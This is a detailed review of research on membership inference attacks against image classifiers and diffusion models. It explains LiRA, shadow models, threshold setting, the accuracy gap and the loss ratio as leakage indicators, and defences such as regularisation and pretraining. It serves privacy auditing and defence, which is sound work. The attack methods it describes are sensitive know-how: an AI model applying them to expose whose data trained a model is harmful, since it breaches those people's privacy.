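Rezaei and Liu also trained AlexNet, ResNet and DenseNet on both CIFAR datasets and attacked each network at various epochs. On CIFAR-10, AlexNet's test loss stopped improving around epoch 80. Until then, the attacks did little better than guessing and raised many false alarms. After that, the attacks improved, but mainly on images that the target misclassified. Further overfitting made little difference on correctly classified images.

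The improvement on misclassified images exposes few people. The longer a network trains, the fewer of its own training images it misclassifies, so a misclassified image is increasingly likely to be a non-member. In most cases, the networks misclassified only a handful of training images after epoch 160, and those were the only members that an attack on misclassified images could find. Rezaei and Liu conclude that membership is very hard to infer for correctly classified images, which make up most of the training set. But their attacks did not account for how hard each image was to classify, and attacks that do so give different results.

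In *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting*, Khalil, Blanco-Justicia and colleagues (2025) followed a small DenseNet through training on CIFAR-10. As the accuracy gap grew, the target's scores for members and non-members diverged. The trained network had a gap of 12.1 points, which would also be the gap attack's advantage, but simple attacks on its loss or on how evenly it spread its probabilities had an advantage of 22.1 points. Much of the leakage therefore came from the network's higher confidence on its training images rather than its higher accuracy on them. A ResNet with about 14 times as many weights had a gap of 16.5 points and an attack advantage of 28.3 points.

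Chen and colleagues checked their standard CIFAR-100 target every ten epochs. The gap was 5.0 points at epoch 10, 22.7 at epoch 100 and 37.4 at epoch 110, then hardly changed over the remaining 90 epochs. The jump after epoch 100 probably came from a drop in the learning rate, since training accuracy rose from 71% to 99% within ten epochs. Attack accuracy rose with training and followed the gap closely, much as *ML-Doctor* had found on face photographs.

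In another experiment, Chen and colleagues gave a share of the training images random wrong labels. A network can't infer a random label from a general rule, so it has to memorise the image. With half of the labels wrong, the network still matched 99.95% of them, but its test accuracy fell from 62.3% to 14.0%. Most of the attacks worked better as the share of wrong labels grew.

The next table compares targets from across their experiments. The confidence attack uses the probability of the true class, with a separate threshold for each class. The quantile attack predicts what score a non-member resembling the candidate would get and checks whether the candidate's score is higher. Chen and colleagues tuned both with the true membership labels, so the figures are close to the best each attack can do. The gap attack column comes from the formula.

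| Target | Accuracy gap | Gap attack | Confidence attack | Quantile attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 classes of ImageNet | 4.5 points | 52.3% | 62.9% | 57.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10.9 points | 55.5% | 66.2% | 61.2% |
| CIFAR-100, Swin-T, pretrained | 13.6 points | 56.8% | 67.8% | 65.2% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50, pretrained | 18.5 points | 59.3% | 58.2% | 72.6% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 37.6 points | 68.8% | 81.9% | 80.5% |
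| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18, 10% wrong labels | 50.5 points | 75.3% | 87.4% | 77.6% |

Chen and colleagues call the gap a consistent indicator of vulnerability, which is roughly right over a range this wide, but the gap is less reliable for comparing similar targets. The pretrained ResNet-50 leaked less than any other target in the table under the confidence attack, including the one with a gap of only 4.5 points, but it leaked more than the three targets with smaller gaps under the quantile attack. Wrong labels helped the confidence attack but hurt the quantile attack. The ranking of targets therefore depends partly on the attack. All of these figures are averages over members and non-members, so they can't show whether a target exposes a few people completely.

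### How LiRA judges each example separately

LiRA, the attack of Carlini and colleagues, compares how likely the target's response to an example is under two bell curves, one for shadow models that trained on the example and one for shadow models that didn't. Raw probabilities bunch up near 0 and 1, so the attacker first converts the probability p of the true class into a score that roughly follows a bell curve:

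score = log(p / (1 − p))

The attacker trains the shadow models on random samples of data, chosen so that each candidate is in half of the samples. The attacker can then use the same models for every candidate.

In an invented example, the target gives each of two cat photographs a 98% probability of being a cat, which is a score of 3.9. All the curves have a standard deviation of 1.

| | Ordinary cat | Unusual cat |
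|---|---|---|
| Average score of models trained without the photograph | 5 | −1 |
| Average score of models trained with it | 6 | 4 |
| Target's score | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.2 | about 156,000 |

An attack that uses only the loss cannot distinguish the two photographs. LiRA's ratio is moderate evidence that the ordinary cat is a non-member, because a model that had trained on it would probably have been even more confident. For the unusual cat, a score of 3.9 is normal if the target trained on it and almost impossible otherwise.

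Carlini and colleagues found the same problem with loss in a real target, a CIFAR-10 classifier with 92% test accuracy and a train-test gap of 8 points. An attack that used only the loss had a balanced accuracy of about 60%. Yet of the 1% of images with the lowest losses, which this attack would most confidently call members, only 48% were members. Easy images had the lowest losses whether or not the target had trained on them. The 1% with the highest losses were all non-members, so the attack could reliably identify some non-members but could not do the same for members.

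At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the loss attack found 0.0% of the members and LiRA found 8.4%. Their balanced accuracies were much closer, at 59.4% and 63.8%. Most of the improvement came from judging each image separately, combined with the conversion and the bell curves. The rest came from also querying the target with flipped and shifted copies of each image, which the target had probably been trained on.

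This result also undermines Rezaei and Liu's conclusion about correctly classified images. Carlini and colleagues' target had 100% training accuracy, so it correctly classified every member that LiRA identified.

LiRA's success dropped quickly with fewer than 64 shadow models. Chen and colleagues trained only five for the attacks that needed them, which may explain why LiRA did worse than the simple confidence attack on many of their targets. A version of LiRA that needs less compute trains no shadow models on the candidates and only checks whether the target's score is unusually high for a non-member. Carlini and colleagues found 7.1% of the members with this version, compared with 8.4% with the full attack.

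### Equal gaps, unequal leakage

Carlini and colleagues used LiRA to test how well the accuracy gap predicts leakage. They trained CIFAR-10 networks of various sizes with different optimisers (the rules for updating the weights) and amounts of data augmentation, then measured the share of each network's members that LiRA found at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Networks with larger gaps generally leaked more, but LiRA found a hundred times as many members for some networks as for others with the same gap. The more accurate networks were clearly more vulnerable.

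These two trends could both hold only because training accuracy varied between networks. If every network had reached 100% training accuracy, the gap would have been 100% minus the test accuracy, so more accurate networks would have had smaller gaps. A network with 70% training accuracy and 62% test accuracy has the same gap as one with 100% and 92%, but it has failed to fit nearly a third of its training images, probably including many of the unusual ones, while the second network has fitted them all. This would explain why the second network leaks more, but Carlini and colleagues didn't test the explanation, and their networks also differed in size and augmentation. Larger networks leaked more, and networks trained with stronger augmentation leaked less.

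In Carlini and colleagues' comparison between datasets, which target leaked more depended on whether leakage was measured on average or by the exposure of a few members. LiRA's AUC rose with the gap between training and test accuracy, so by that measure the CIFAR-10 target, with 90% test accuracy, leaked less than the ImageNet target, with 65%. At low false-positive rates, the CIFAR-10 target leaked more. The ImageNet attack used 64 shadow models instead of 256, which may explain part of the reversal, though Carlini and colleagues found diminishing benefits beyond 64 on CIFAR-10.

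Even average leakage can change a lot while the gap stays nearly the same. Khalil and colleagues retrained their DenseNet with label smoothing, which replaces each correct label with a slightly less certain one, such as 90% cat instead of 100%. The gap grew only from 12.1 to 13.5 points, but the attacker's advantage rose from 22.1 to 37.0 points. They suggest that label smoothing leaves a recognisable pattern in the network's outputs for training images. The accuracy gap doesn't reflect such a pattern because it depends only on whether the top label is correct.

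*Membership-Doctor* (He, Li and colleagues, 2022), a comparison of nine membership attacks, argues that the gap is a weak predictor for this reason. In its experiments, attack success correlated much better with the distance between the loss distributions of members and non-members. This is unsurprising because many attacks exploit exactly this distance, but it makes the distance a more useful warning sign than the gap. The distance is still an average over all examples, so it can miss a small number of exposed records.

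### What a small gap can hide

The accuracy gap is itself an average of effects on individual examples. Over many training runs on random samples,

accuracy gap = average over examples of [P(correct if trained on it) − P(correct if not trained on it)]

A gap of one percentage point between training and test accuracy could mean that training on any example makes the target one percentage point more likely to classify it correctly. An attacker could do almost nothing with that. The same gap could also mean that the target classifies 99% of examples the same way whether or not it trained on them, but classifies the other 1% correctly if and only if it trained on them. An attacker who can tell which examples belong to that 1% can determine their membership with certainty. In a training set of 20,000 people, that would be 200 of them.

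*Understanding Membership Inferences on Well-Generalized Learning Models* (Long, Bindschaedler and colleagues, 2018) presents an attack on models that aren't overfitted. Earlier attacks on such models assumed that the attacker controlled the training program and could hide information in the model. Here the attacker can only query the model, but carefully chooses whose membership to infer.

The attacker first trains reference models on similar data and compares records using the numbers these models compute just before the final probabilities. The attacker avoids records that are likely to have close neighbours in the training set, because the target might respond the same way if it had trained on a neighbour instead. For each of the other records, the attacker collects the losses of reference models that didn't train on it. If the target's loss is lower than nearly all of these, the attacker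 declares the record a member. This is close to the version of LiRA that takes less compute, which came three years later.

Long and colleagues trained 100 target models on each of three datasets: census records (Adult), measurements of breast cells (Cancer) and handwritten digits (MNIST). Each attacked record was in the training sets of exactly half the targets. The table gives the results at a significance threshold of 0.01.

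| Dataset | Training and test accuracy | Records selected | Members found | Non-members wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 85%, 85% | 13 of 20,000 | 34 of 650 (5.2%) | 12 of 650 (1.8%) |
| Cancer | 95%, 94% | 5 of 200 | 8 of 250 (3.2%) | 1 of 250 (0.4%) |
| MNIST | 99%, 98% | 16 of 20,000 | 591 of 800 (73.9%) | 42 of 800 (5.3%) |

The evidence that overfitting is unnecessary comes mostly from MNIST. On the other two datasets, the attack missed about 95% or more of the members, even among the records it had picked as the most vulnerable. Long and colleagues report a precision of 93% on MNIST, but that depends on half of the cases being members. With the same error rates and one member in a hundred, only about 12% of the flagged records would be members. At a much stricter threshold, however, the attack still found 195 of the 800 members and flagged no non-members, which is convincing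 evidence that some records were exposed.

Average measures would have missed these records, because an attack that identified all 16 MNIST images perfectly and guessed on the rest would have a balanced accuracy of 50.04%. The strength of the attack matters too. When Long and colleagues tried Shokri and colleagues' older shadow-model attack on the same 16 images, at most about half of the images it flagged were members.

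Carlini and colleagues later tested an attack of this kind on CIFAR-10. Its balanced accuracy was only 53.5%, the lowest of the attacks they compared, because it made no confident guesses about most images. But at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it found 2.2% of the members, more than any other attack except LiRA.

Long and colleagues also varied how long they trained the MNIST targets. Training and test accuracy were 97% and 96% after 1,000 epochs, and 99% and 98% after 10,000. The gap was one point in both cases, but the share of members found rose from 6.1% to 73.9%. The attack selected 28 records for the shorter training and 16 for the longer, and rounding to whole percentages could hide a change in the gap, but a twelvefold increase is hard to attribute to either. Longer training made the targets more accurate, but it also made them reveal much more about a few records, and the gap did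 not reflect this.

An attacker may not need to query the record itself. For one census record, Long and colleagues searched for other inputs on which training with the record tended to change a model's answers. Querying the target with 15 such inputs revealed the record's membership in 14% of the targets that had trained on it, with no false alarms, whereas querying the record itself at the same threshold revealed nothing. Because this was a single record, we can't tell how common such cases are.

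Whether overfitting is necessary therefore depends on its definition. Membership inference can work without a gap between average training and test performance. But the record must have some detectable influence on the target model, because no attack that relies on the model's answers could work if they were the same whether or not it had trained on the record. Long and colleagues call this effect unique influence and treat overfitting as a special case of it. Khalil and colleagues describe much the same thing as overfitting to the unique aspects of particular examples.

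### Which records remain exposed?

Unusual records are the most exposed, and the best evidence comes from an experiment in which Carlini and colleagues planted some. They added 1,000 images to the 50,000 in the CIFAR-10 training set, trained shadow models on random samples of the result, and measured how far apart the two LiRA curves were for each added image:

distance = |average score with − average score without| / (sum of the two standard deviations)

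In the invented example, the distance is 0.5 for the ordinary cat and 2.5 for the unusual one. In the real experiment, the distance was close to 0 for most original CIFAR-10 images. It was larger for added ImageNet photographs of the same kinds of object, larger again for CIFAR-100 images with random labels, and largest for CIFAR-10 images with random labels. Mislabelled images are so revealing because a model that hasn't trained on them will confidently predict a different label. The same effect probably contributed to Chen and colleagues' results with wrong labels.

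An image can be unusual and still be hard to identify as training data. Carlini and colleagues compared individual CIFAR-10 images across 1,024 models and found some unusual images that a network fitted easily once it had trained on them, and others that it still fitted poorly. The first kind is easier to identify because training on such an image changes its loss more.

Khalil and colleagues looked for images vulnerable to membership inference in a target they had trained with weight decay and dropout, which randomly switches off some of a network's units during training. They describe this target as not overfitted, though its gap was still 8.1 points and the attacker's advantage was 15.4. The images they identified as most vulnerable were mostly at the edges of their classes, such as a cat behind a red net and a tiny bird in a large sky. For these images, the network often relied on irrelevant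 details, such as the net.

This fits the other findings, but the method was weaker. Khalil and colleagues chose the images using one loss threshold for all of them, at a false-positive rate of 1%, and left measuring the true-positive rate at low false-positive rates to future work. Carlini and colleagues found that a single threshold did no better than chance on the images with the lowest losses. If that was also true here, some of the "vulnerable" images may simply have had low losses.

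A developer can't always treat exposed records as errors and safely delete them. Long and colleagues' 16 exposed digits included eights written at unusual angles. Such images are rare, which makes their influence easy to detect, but they may also help the model recognise other people's slanted eights.

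## How much do classifiers trained for good performance leak?

Classifiers with similar test accuracy can leak very different amounts about their training data. In March 2026, Jebreel and Sánchez tested CIFAR-10 classifiers with LiRA, the attack that compares a target with shadow models trained with and without each candidate. Two kinds of classifier were both about 94% accurate, but at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the attack found 10.3% of the members for one kind and 2.7% for the other, which was much less confident about its training images. A third kind, which started from pretrained weights, was 97% accurate, and the attack found only 0.5% of its members.

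### Public benchmark models

Zhang and colleagues attacked SecurityNet's benchmark models with three simple methods. The first was the gap attack. The second used modified entropy, a score based on the probability the model gives the true class and how it divides the rest among the other classes. In the third, the attacker trained a small neural network on the target's outputs for known members and non-members.

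On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, the entropy attack had an average AUC of about 0.565, and the neural network attack usually did no better than guessing. Earlier papers reported much higher success on the same datasets against models the researchers had trained themselves. Zhang and colleagues think the benchmark models leaked less because they were more accurate and had smaller gaps between training and test accuracy. If so, testing on heavily overfitted research models exaggerates how well these attacks would work on carefully tuned public models.

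However, a model can still leak after tuning has made it about as good as its data allow. The entropy attack had an AUC above 0.8 on nearly all the bird classifiers, which were trained on only about 30 photographs per species.

The weaker cluster of CIFAR-10 security models, by contrast, looked less vulnerable than benchmark models with a similar accuracy gap. An evaluator who used them as stand-ins for a company's model would therefore underestimate its risk. They probably looked less vulnerable because, at the same gap, a less accurate model has fitted fewer of its training images.

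Two ResNet-18 networks that Rahmani and colleagues trained on the same images had similar gaps between training and test accuracy but leaked very different amounts. The first, a copy saved early in training, had 86.0% training accuracy and 68.3% test accuracy, a gap of 17.7 points. LiRA found 0.16% of its members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The second was fully trained with random alterations to the images. Its gap was 18.6 points (99.4% against 80.8%), and LiRA found 2.91% of its members at the same false-positive rate, 18 times as many. The difference may be partly due to the attack, because Rahmani and colleagues don't say whether they also stopped the shadow models early.

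They then attacked more than 1,000 targets with the same architecture. Leakage rose with the gap, and among targets with equal gaps, the more accurate ones tended to leak more, which agrees with SecurityNet. The gap predicted leakage better than test accuracy alone, since leakage varied up to tenfold between targets with the same gap and up to a hundredfold between targets with the same test accuracy.

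SecurityNet's AUC of 0.565 is also less reassuring than it seems. On the second kind of CIFAR-10 classifier, a simple attack with one threshold for all images had a similar AUC of 0.562. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, that attack found 0.11% of the members, about what guessing would find, while LiRA found 2.7%. Zhang and colleagues didn't run LiRA, so their results can't show whether the benchmark models exposed a few images completely.

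### The same data, trained three ways

Jebreel and Sánchez trained 256 models in each setting, each on a random half of the dataset, so that every example was in the training data of 128 of them. Each model in turn served as the target, with the other 255 as its shadow models, and the results are averages over all 256 targets.

The baseline targets used the training recipe from Carlini and colleagues' LiRA paper. For images, that meant augmenting the training data with random crops, flips and Cutout, which blanks out a square of the picture.

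The regularised image targets were trained with rotation, recolouring and CutMix in place of Cutout. CutMix pastes part of one photograph into another and mixes their labels in proportion to the area each occupies. Training also used 10% dropout and twice the weight decay.

The pretrained targets were EfficientNet-V2 networks that had been trained on ImageNet. They were then trained for five epochs on the new data, with similar image alterations and heavier regularisation. The table also includes Purchase-100, which contains shopping records sorted into 100 classes. For these figures, the evaluator tuned the threshold on each target's own members and non-members.

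| Target | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Loss ratio | Members found at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, baseline | 99.94% | 93.63% | 71.0 | 10.268% |
| CIFAR-10, regularised | 98.78% | 94.09% | 1.88 | 2.723% |
| CIFAR-10, pretrained | 98.70% | 97.00% | 1.36 | 0.521% |
| CIFAR-100, baseline | 96.75% | 69.30% | 10.16 | 15.791% |
| CIFAR-100, regularised | 79.75% | 68.24% | 1.50 | 3.097% |
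| CIFAR-100, pretrained | 92.71% | 83.56% | 1.84 | 2.367% |
| GTSRB, baseline | 99.30% | 98.69% | 1.37 | 0.274% |
| GTSRB, pretrained | 99.29% | 98.94% | 1.01 | 0.109% |
| Purchase-100, baseline | 99.70% | 94.91% | 1.70 | 4.491% |
| Purchase-100, regularised | 96.66% | 93.18% | 1.22 | 0.825% |

Guessing would find 0.1% of the members, so the pretrained traffic-sign classifiers leaked almost nothing by this measure. Even their baseline versions leaked very little.

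The table somewhat overstates the improvement on CIFAR-10 because it shows only the version of LiRA that gives each image's bell curves their own width. Another version, which uses one width for all images, worked better on the regularised and pretrained targets, finding 3.5% and 0.83% of their members. A fair comparison uses the best attack on each target. The reduction is then about threefold from regularisation and twelvefold with pretraining added, compared with fourfold and twentyfold from the figures in the table. Since each CIFAR-10 target had about 25,000 training images, the better attack still found roughly 870 members of a regularised target and 210 of a pretrained one, with about 25 false alarms each.

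### Did better training reduce the leakage?

The loss ratio on CIFAR-10 fell from 71 to 1.88 because the regularised targets did worse on their training images than the baseline targets did. Their average training loss rose from 0.003 to 0.135, which corresponds to a drop from 99.7% to 87% in the probability given to the true class. Test loss also rose slightly, from 0.227 to 0.254, even though test accuracy improved by half a percentage point.

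The pretrained traffic-sign classifiers are a more extreme case. They were nearly 99% accurate, but their test loss was 0.32, about five times the baseline's, which suggests they were seriously underconfident. This would matter only to someone who relies on the probabilities rather than just the label.

A further experiment shows how loosely accuracy and leakage are connected. Jebreel and Sánchez trained one architecture, a small Wide ResNet, on CIFAR-10 in 22 ways and attacked it with the shared-width version of LiRA. Six of the results are:

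| Training | Test accuracy | Loss ratio | Members found at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crops and flips | 93.03% | 714 | 8.47% |
| Crops, flips and Cutout (the baseline) | 93.76% | 26.1 | 5.93% |
| Crops, flips, rotation, recolouring and CutMix | 93.69% | 1.59 | 1.87% |
| The same, with 10% dropout and double weight decay | 93.18% | 1.42 | 1.21% |
| Baseline with 50% dropout | 89.97% | 1.75 | 1.01% |
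| Baseline with 100 times the weight decay | 18.92% | 1.00 | 0.10% |

Adding Cutout raised accuracy and reduced leakage. Replacing it with rotation, recolouring and CutMix reduced leakage by two-thirds and left accuracy almost unchanged. Further reductions in leakage came with lower accuracy, and the model in the table that leaked least was too inaccurate to be useful.

The second recipe was the most accurate of all 22, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have had no reason to prefer the third. Jebreel and Sánchez selected their regularised settings partly because these brought the loss ratio below 2 while keeping accuracy close to the baseline. Their results show what a developer can achieve by watching for overconfidence, but not that pursuing accuracy alone would achieve the same. Regularisation also sometimes reduced test accuracy, by 1.1 points on CIFAR-100 and 1.7 on Purchase-100.

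Other experiments also show that higher accuracy and lower leakage often go together. When Rahmani and colleagues used Cutout alone, test accuracy stayed at about 76.5%, while leakage, measured as the share of members found, fell from 19.6% to 10.0%. Random flips alone lowered accuracy to 72.6% and leakage to 4.5%. All their image alterations together raised accuracy to 89.2% and reduced leakage to 0.18%.

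The training settings that maximize accuracy differ from those that minimize leakage, though. Khalil and colleagues got their highest CIFAR-10 accuracy, 91.8%, from the target with weight decay and dropout. Raising its dropout from 25% to 50% cut the attacker's advantage from 15.4 to 7.5 points but reduced accuracy to 84.9%.

### The loss ratio as a warning sign

Jebreel and Sánchez plotted the loss ratio against LiRA's success for 41 configurations and found that higher ratios went with more leakage. They suggest that developers could monitor the ratio as an indicator of privacy risk without running an attack. This seems sensible for comparing versions of one model on one dataset. In the Wide ResNet experiment, leakage fell substantially as the ratio fell from 714 to 1.59. The accuracy gap could hardly have changed much, because the models were all about 93% accurate and nearly perfect on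 their training data.

The ratio predicts leakage less well across datasets. The CIFAR-100 baseline had a lower ratio than the CIFAR-10 baseline (10 versus 71) but leaked 50% more. On CIFAR-100, pretraining raised the ratio from 1.50 to 1.84 while leakage fell. Jebreel and Sánchez describe models with ratios below 2 as much less vulnerable, yet the Purchase-100 baseline had a ratio of 1.70 and exposed 4.5% of its members.

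A useless model can also have a ratio near 1, as the 18.9% accurate network above does, so Jebreel and Sánchez advise reading the ratio alongside accuracy and test loss. Because the ratio is an average, a few records can also be badly exposed even when it is near 1.

### What pretraining adds, and whose data it leaves out

The pretrained CIFAR-10 targets had a different architecture from the others, so Jebreel and Sánchez also fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-18. It was 95.1% accurate, against 94.1% for the regularised ResNet-18 trained from scratch, and LiRA found 0.78% of its members instead of 2.72%. The pretrained network also had a different optimiser, more dropout and more weight decay, and it trained for 10 epochs instead of up to 100. Any of these differences could have reduced the leakage, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of pretraining, although they present it as doing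 so.

Each of these CIFAR-10 targets had about 2,500 training images per class. An owner with less data might get less protection. Bai, Pradhan and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Comparison of Membership Inference Attacks in Deep Transfer Learning*, attacked pretrained networks they had fine-tuned on varying numbers of examples per class. Most attacks, including LiRA, succeeded more often when there were fewer examples per class. This weakens the case for pretraining as a privacy measure, because people with small datasets have the most reason to use it.

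The members in all these tests are the fine-tuning examples. None of the tests checked whether the pretrained classifiers also reveal which ImageNet photographs they were pretrained on. *TMI! Finetuned Models Leak Private Information from their Pretraining Data* (Abascal, Wu and colleagues, 2023) showed that this can happen even when the attacker can query only the fine-tuned model.

Their attack can't rely on the probability of the true class, because a model fine-tuned to recognise breeds of pet may have no class for a pretraining photograph of a bus. The attacker instead pretrains and fine-tunes shadow models, records all the probabilities they return for each photograph, and trains a classifier to infer from these whether a model was pretrained on that photograph. This requires data resembling both the pretraining and the fine-tuning sets. The attack worked on several image tasks, including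 some where pretraining had hardly helped the model and some where the fine-tuning used differential privacy, which limits the influence of each fine-tuning example. Low leakage of the fine-tuning data is therefore not evidence that the pretraining data is protected.

### Setting a threshold without the answers

Jebreel and Sánchez then repeated the tests as an outside attacker would have to, setting the threshold from shadow models instead of the target's true membership labels. For each target, they found the threshold that would give the intended false-positive rate on each of the other 255 models, and used the median. They also calculated the PPV, the share of flagged examples that are members, for cases where members make up 50%, 10% or 1% of the candidates.

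With an intended false-positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA found 0.559% of the members of the pretrained CIFAR-10 targets and wrongly flagged 0.112% of the non-members. If one candidate in ten is a member,

PPV = (0.1 × 0.559) / (0.1 × 0.559 + 0.9 × 0.112) = 36%

If 10,000 of 100,000 candidates are members, the attacker would flag about 56 members and 101 non-members against the pretrained targets. Against the baseline targets, the true-positive rate was 10.245% and the false-positive rate was 0.101%, so the attacker would flag about 1,025 members and 91 non-members. The positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged candidates who are members, would then be 92%. If only one candidate in a hundred is a member, the PPV is about 51% for the baseline targets and 5% for the pretrained targets.

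An attacker who wants more certainty can use a stricter threshold. Jebreel and Sánchez also aimed for a false-positive rate of 0.001%. With about 25,000 non-members per target, that allows a quarter of a false alarm, which in practice means none. A threshold tuned on the target's own labels therefore has a PPV of 100% by construction, however rare members are. With a threshold from shadow models, some false alarms get through:

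| CIFAR-10 target and LiRA version | Members found | Non-members flagged | Mean PPV, 10% members | Mean PPV, 1% members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, separate widths | 3.990% | 0.002% | 99.5% | 94.7% |
| Regularised, separate widths | 0.224% | 0.033% | 90.9% | 66.5% |
| Regularised, shared width | 0.636% | 0.002% | 96.7% | 80.1% |
| Pretrained, separate widths | 0.084% | 0.017% | 70.8% | 49.1% |
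| Pretrained, shared width | 0.084% | 0.002% | 83.5% | 59.3% |

When a tenth of the candidates are members, the second row lists a PPV of 90.9%, but putting the row's two rates into the formula gives 43%. The figures differ because Jebreel and Sánchez calculated a PPV for each target and then averaged them, and the false-positive rate varied widely between targets. Its standard deviation was 0.466 percentage points, 14 times the mean.

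Suppose that LiRA finds 0.2% of the members of each of 100 targets. On 99 of them it raises no false alarms, so its PPV is 100%. On the last, it flags 3.3% of the non-members, and its PPV is below 1%. The mean PPV is 99%, but the PPV calculated from the mean true-positive and false-positive rates (0.2% and 0.033%) is only 40%. The mean PPV describes what an attacker can expect from a typical target, while the PPV from the mean rates is the share of accusations that would be correct if someone attacked all 100 targets and pooled the results. An attacker might notice the failure on the last target, since the attack would flag far more candidates than usual.

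Jebreel and Sánchez conclude that positive results are often unreliable for well-regularised models. This holds for the pretrained targets and for separate widths, but less so for the third row, where the attacker finds about 160 of a regularised target's 25,000 members and raises, on average, one false alarm for every two targets. Even when members are rare, most of the images it flags are members.

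The attacker in these tests still has big advantages, including data from the same source as the target's and knowledge of how the owner trained the target. Rahmani and colleagues found that copying the owner's image alterations when training the shadow models made LiRA up to five times as successful against a target trained with one fairly simple set of alterations. But it made the attack worse against a target trained with all the alterations combined. Tests that use only one kind of shadow model may therefore underestimate leakage.

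### Do the same images stay exposed?

Jebreel and Sánchez repeated the whole experiment on regularised CIFAR-10 targets 12 times, changing only the random seeds. At an intended false-positive rate of 0.001%, two runs shared, on average, 954 of the 2,142 images that either had flagged. Only 367 of the 4,833 images flagged in at least one run were flagged in all 12, an overlap of 7.6%. At a rate of 0.1%, the overlap across all 12 runs was 15.2%. Changing the architecture or training recipe in addition to the seeds reduced agreement further.

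These figures make the results look more random than they are. An image counted as flagged in a run if the attack identified it in at least one of the 128 models trained on it, so the lists include images flagged by chance. The overlap between 12 lists is also a strict measure. If the attack flagged each of a fixed group of images with 90% probability in every run, only 28% of them would appear on all 12 lists.

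The results still varied between runs under a stricter rule for excluding flukes. When Jebreel and Sánchez counted only images that the attack identified in at least 64 of the 128 models and never flagged wrongly, 401 images qualified in at least one run, but none qualified in all 12. Chance in training, such as the starting weights and the order of the images, evidently affects which images a model exposes most.

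Rankings were more stable. Jebreel and Sánchez ranked all 50,000 images by how much higher LiRA's scores were for models trained with the image than for models trained without it. On average, two runs shared 330 of their 500 most exposed images, and 134 images were in the top 500 in every run. Of the images that dropped out of the top 1% in some run, about 70% were still in the top 3% and 90% in the top 6%.

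A developer who wants to protect the most exposed people should therefore not rely on the list from one training run, and would do better to protect a larger group of the highest-ranked people. But disagreement between runs doesn't make any particular model safe. A company normally releases one trained model, and the people it exposes are still exposed, even if another random seed would have exposed others.

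### Would a stronger attack find more?

Jebreel and Sánchez tested only LiRA and a simple threshold attack. They expect other attacks that see only the target's outputs to do no better when there are plenty of shadow models. Results for *BaVarIA*, a newer attack in *Exponential-Family Membership Inference* (2026), support this. With 64 shadow models, it found more members than LiRA at a false-positive rate of 1% on 10 of 12 test cases, but with many more shadow models the two attacks converged. Using BaVarIA would probably have changed little in a study with 256 shadow models. The test cases used models trained without data augmentation or dropout, so they are weaker evidence about the regularised targets.

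An attacker with more access can do better. Bai and colleagues also tested the Inverse Hessian Attack, which uses the target's weights and every training record except the one in question. LiRA was the strongest attack in most of their tests, but it weakened as the number of training examples grew. On PatchCamelyon, a collection of microscope images of tissue, the Inverse Hessian Attack instead became more successful with large training sets and clearly outperformed LiRA. Few outsiders could run this attack, but a company auditing its own model could, and it might find leakage even when LiRA's success rate is low.

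## What changes when a generative model sees each example only once?

Developers usually train image classifiers on each example dozens or hundreds of times, but they often train large generative models with only one pass over an enormous dataset. After one pass, simple membership inference attacks do little better than guessing on a typical example. LiRA, which compares the target with shadow models trained with and without each candidate, does somewhat better. Even so, its AUC stayed below 0.7 on language models trained on a typical amount of data. Leakage rises when a developer repeats the data or fine-tunes a model on a small dataset. Some attacks appeared to work well on one-pass models largely because the members and non-members in the tests came from different sources.

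### Why one pass leaves a weaker trace

A model trained on an example hundreds of times may fit it almost perfectly, including details that no general rule would predict. In a single pass, the example contributes to only one weight update, and thousands of later updates for other examples can undo part of it. Only the lasting effect of that one update can distinguish the example from a non-member. The losses recorded during a single pass are essentially losses on unseen data, because the model has not yet trained on an example when its loss is computed.

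The size of the dataset matters too, because a model can store only a limited amount. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) estimates that GPT-style language models can store about 3.6 bits per weight. At that rate, one model the paper mentions, with 8 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens (words or pieces of words), could store about 29 billion bits. That is about 0.002 bits per token, or 2 bits for a 1,000-token article. This is only an average, and the model could store a few articles in full and almost nothing of the rest.

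Few passes and large datasets usually go together, and many experiments change both at once.

### CopyMark and the blind baseline

Most image generators are diffusion models. Training mixes an image with random noise, and the network learns to predict the noise:

noisy image = √a · image + √(1 − a) · noise

loss = ‖noise − predicted noise‖²

The number a sets the noise level, from almost no noise when a is near 1 to almost pure noise when a is near 0. A loss-based attack adds noise to a candidate image and classifies the image as a member if the network predicts the noise unusually well.

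Liang and You (2024) found in *Real-World Benchmarks Make Membership Inference Attacks Fail on Diffusion Models* that the usual tests of membership inference were too easy. Most used small generators trained for 300 to 4,096 passes over at most 50,000 images. Another common test used Stable Diffusion v1.5, which was trained for one pass over about 600 million images, but took members and non-members from different collections.

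The CopyMark benchmark includes two of the older tests and three new ones. Each test uses 2,500 members and 2,500 non-members to set the attack's threshold, and the same number of fresh images to check it. SecMI, PIA and PFAMI in the table are loss-based attacks.

| Target | Passes | Source of members / non-members | SecMI AUC | PIA AUC | PFAMI AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face generator | 500 | CelebA / FFHQ | 0.613 | 0.625 | 0.917 |
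| Stable Diffusion v1.5 | 1 | LAION / MS-COCO | 0.699 | 0.762 | 0.587 |
| Stable Diffusion v1.5 | 1 | LAION / LAION | 0.523 | 0.535 | 0.510 |
| CommonCanvas-XL | 1 | CommonCatalog / MS-COCO | 0.500 | 0.518 | 0.503 |
| Kohaku-XL | 1 | HakuBooru / HakuBooru | 0.501 | 0.505 | 0.498 |

PFAMI's AUC was 0.917 on the face generator trained for 500 passes over its data and 0.510 on Stable Diffusion with matched non-members. The number of passes may not explain the whole difference, because the face generator's members were celebrity photographs from CelebA and its non-members were Flickr photographs from FFHQ. An attack could score well by telling the two collections apart.

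Liang and You checked for this with a blind baseline, an ordinary image classifier trained to separate members from non-members without querying the target. If it succeeds, the two groups must differ in some visible way, and an attack's success on them is weak evidence that the target memorised anything.

| Target and source of non-members | Members flagged by blind baseline | Non-members flagged by blind baseline |
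|---|---|---|
| Face generator, FFHQ | 99.3% | 0.9% |
| Stable Diffusion, MS-COCO | 90.0% | 11.6% |
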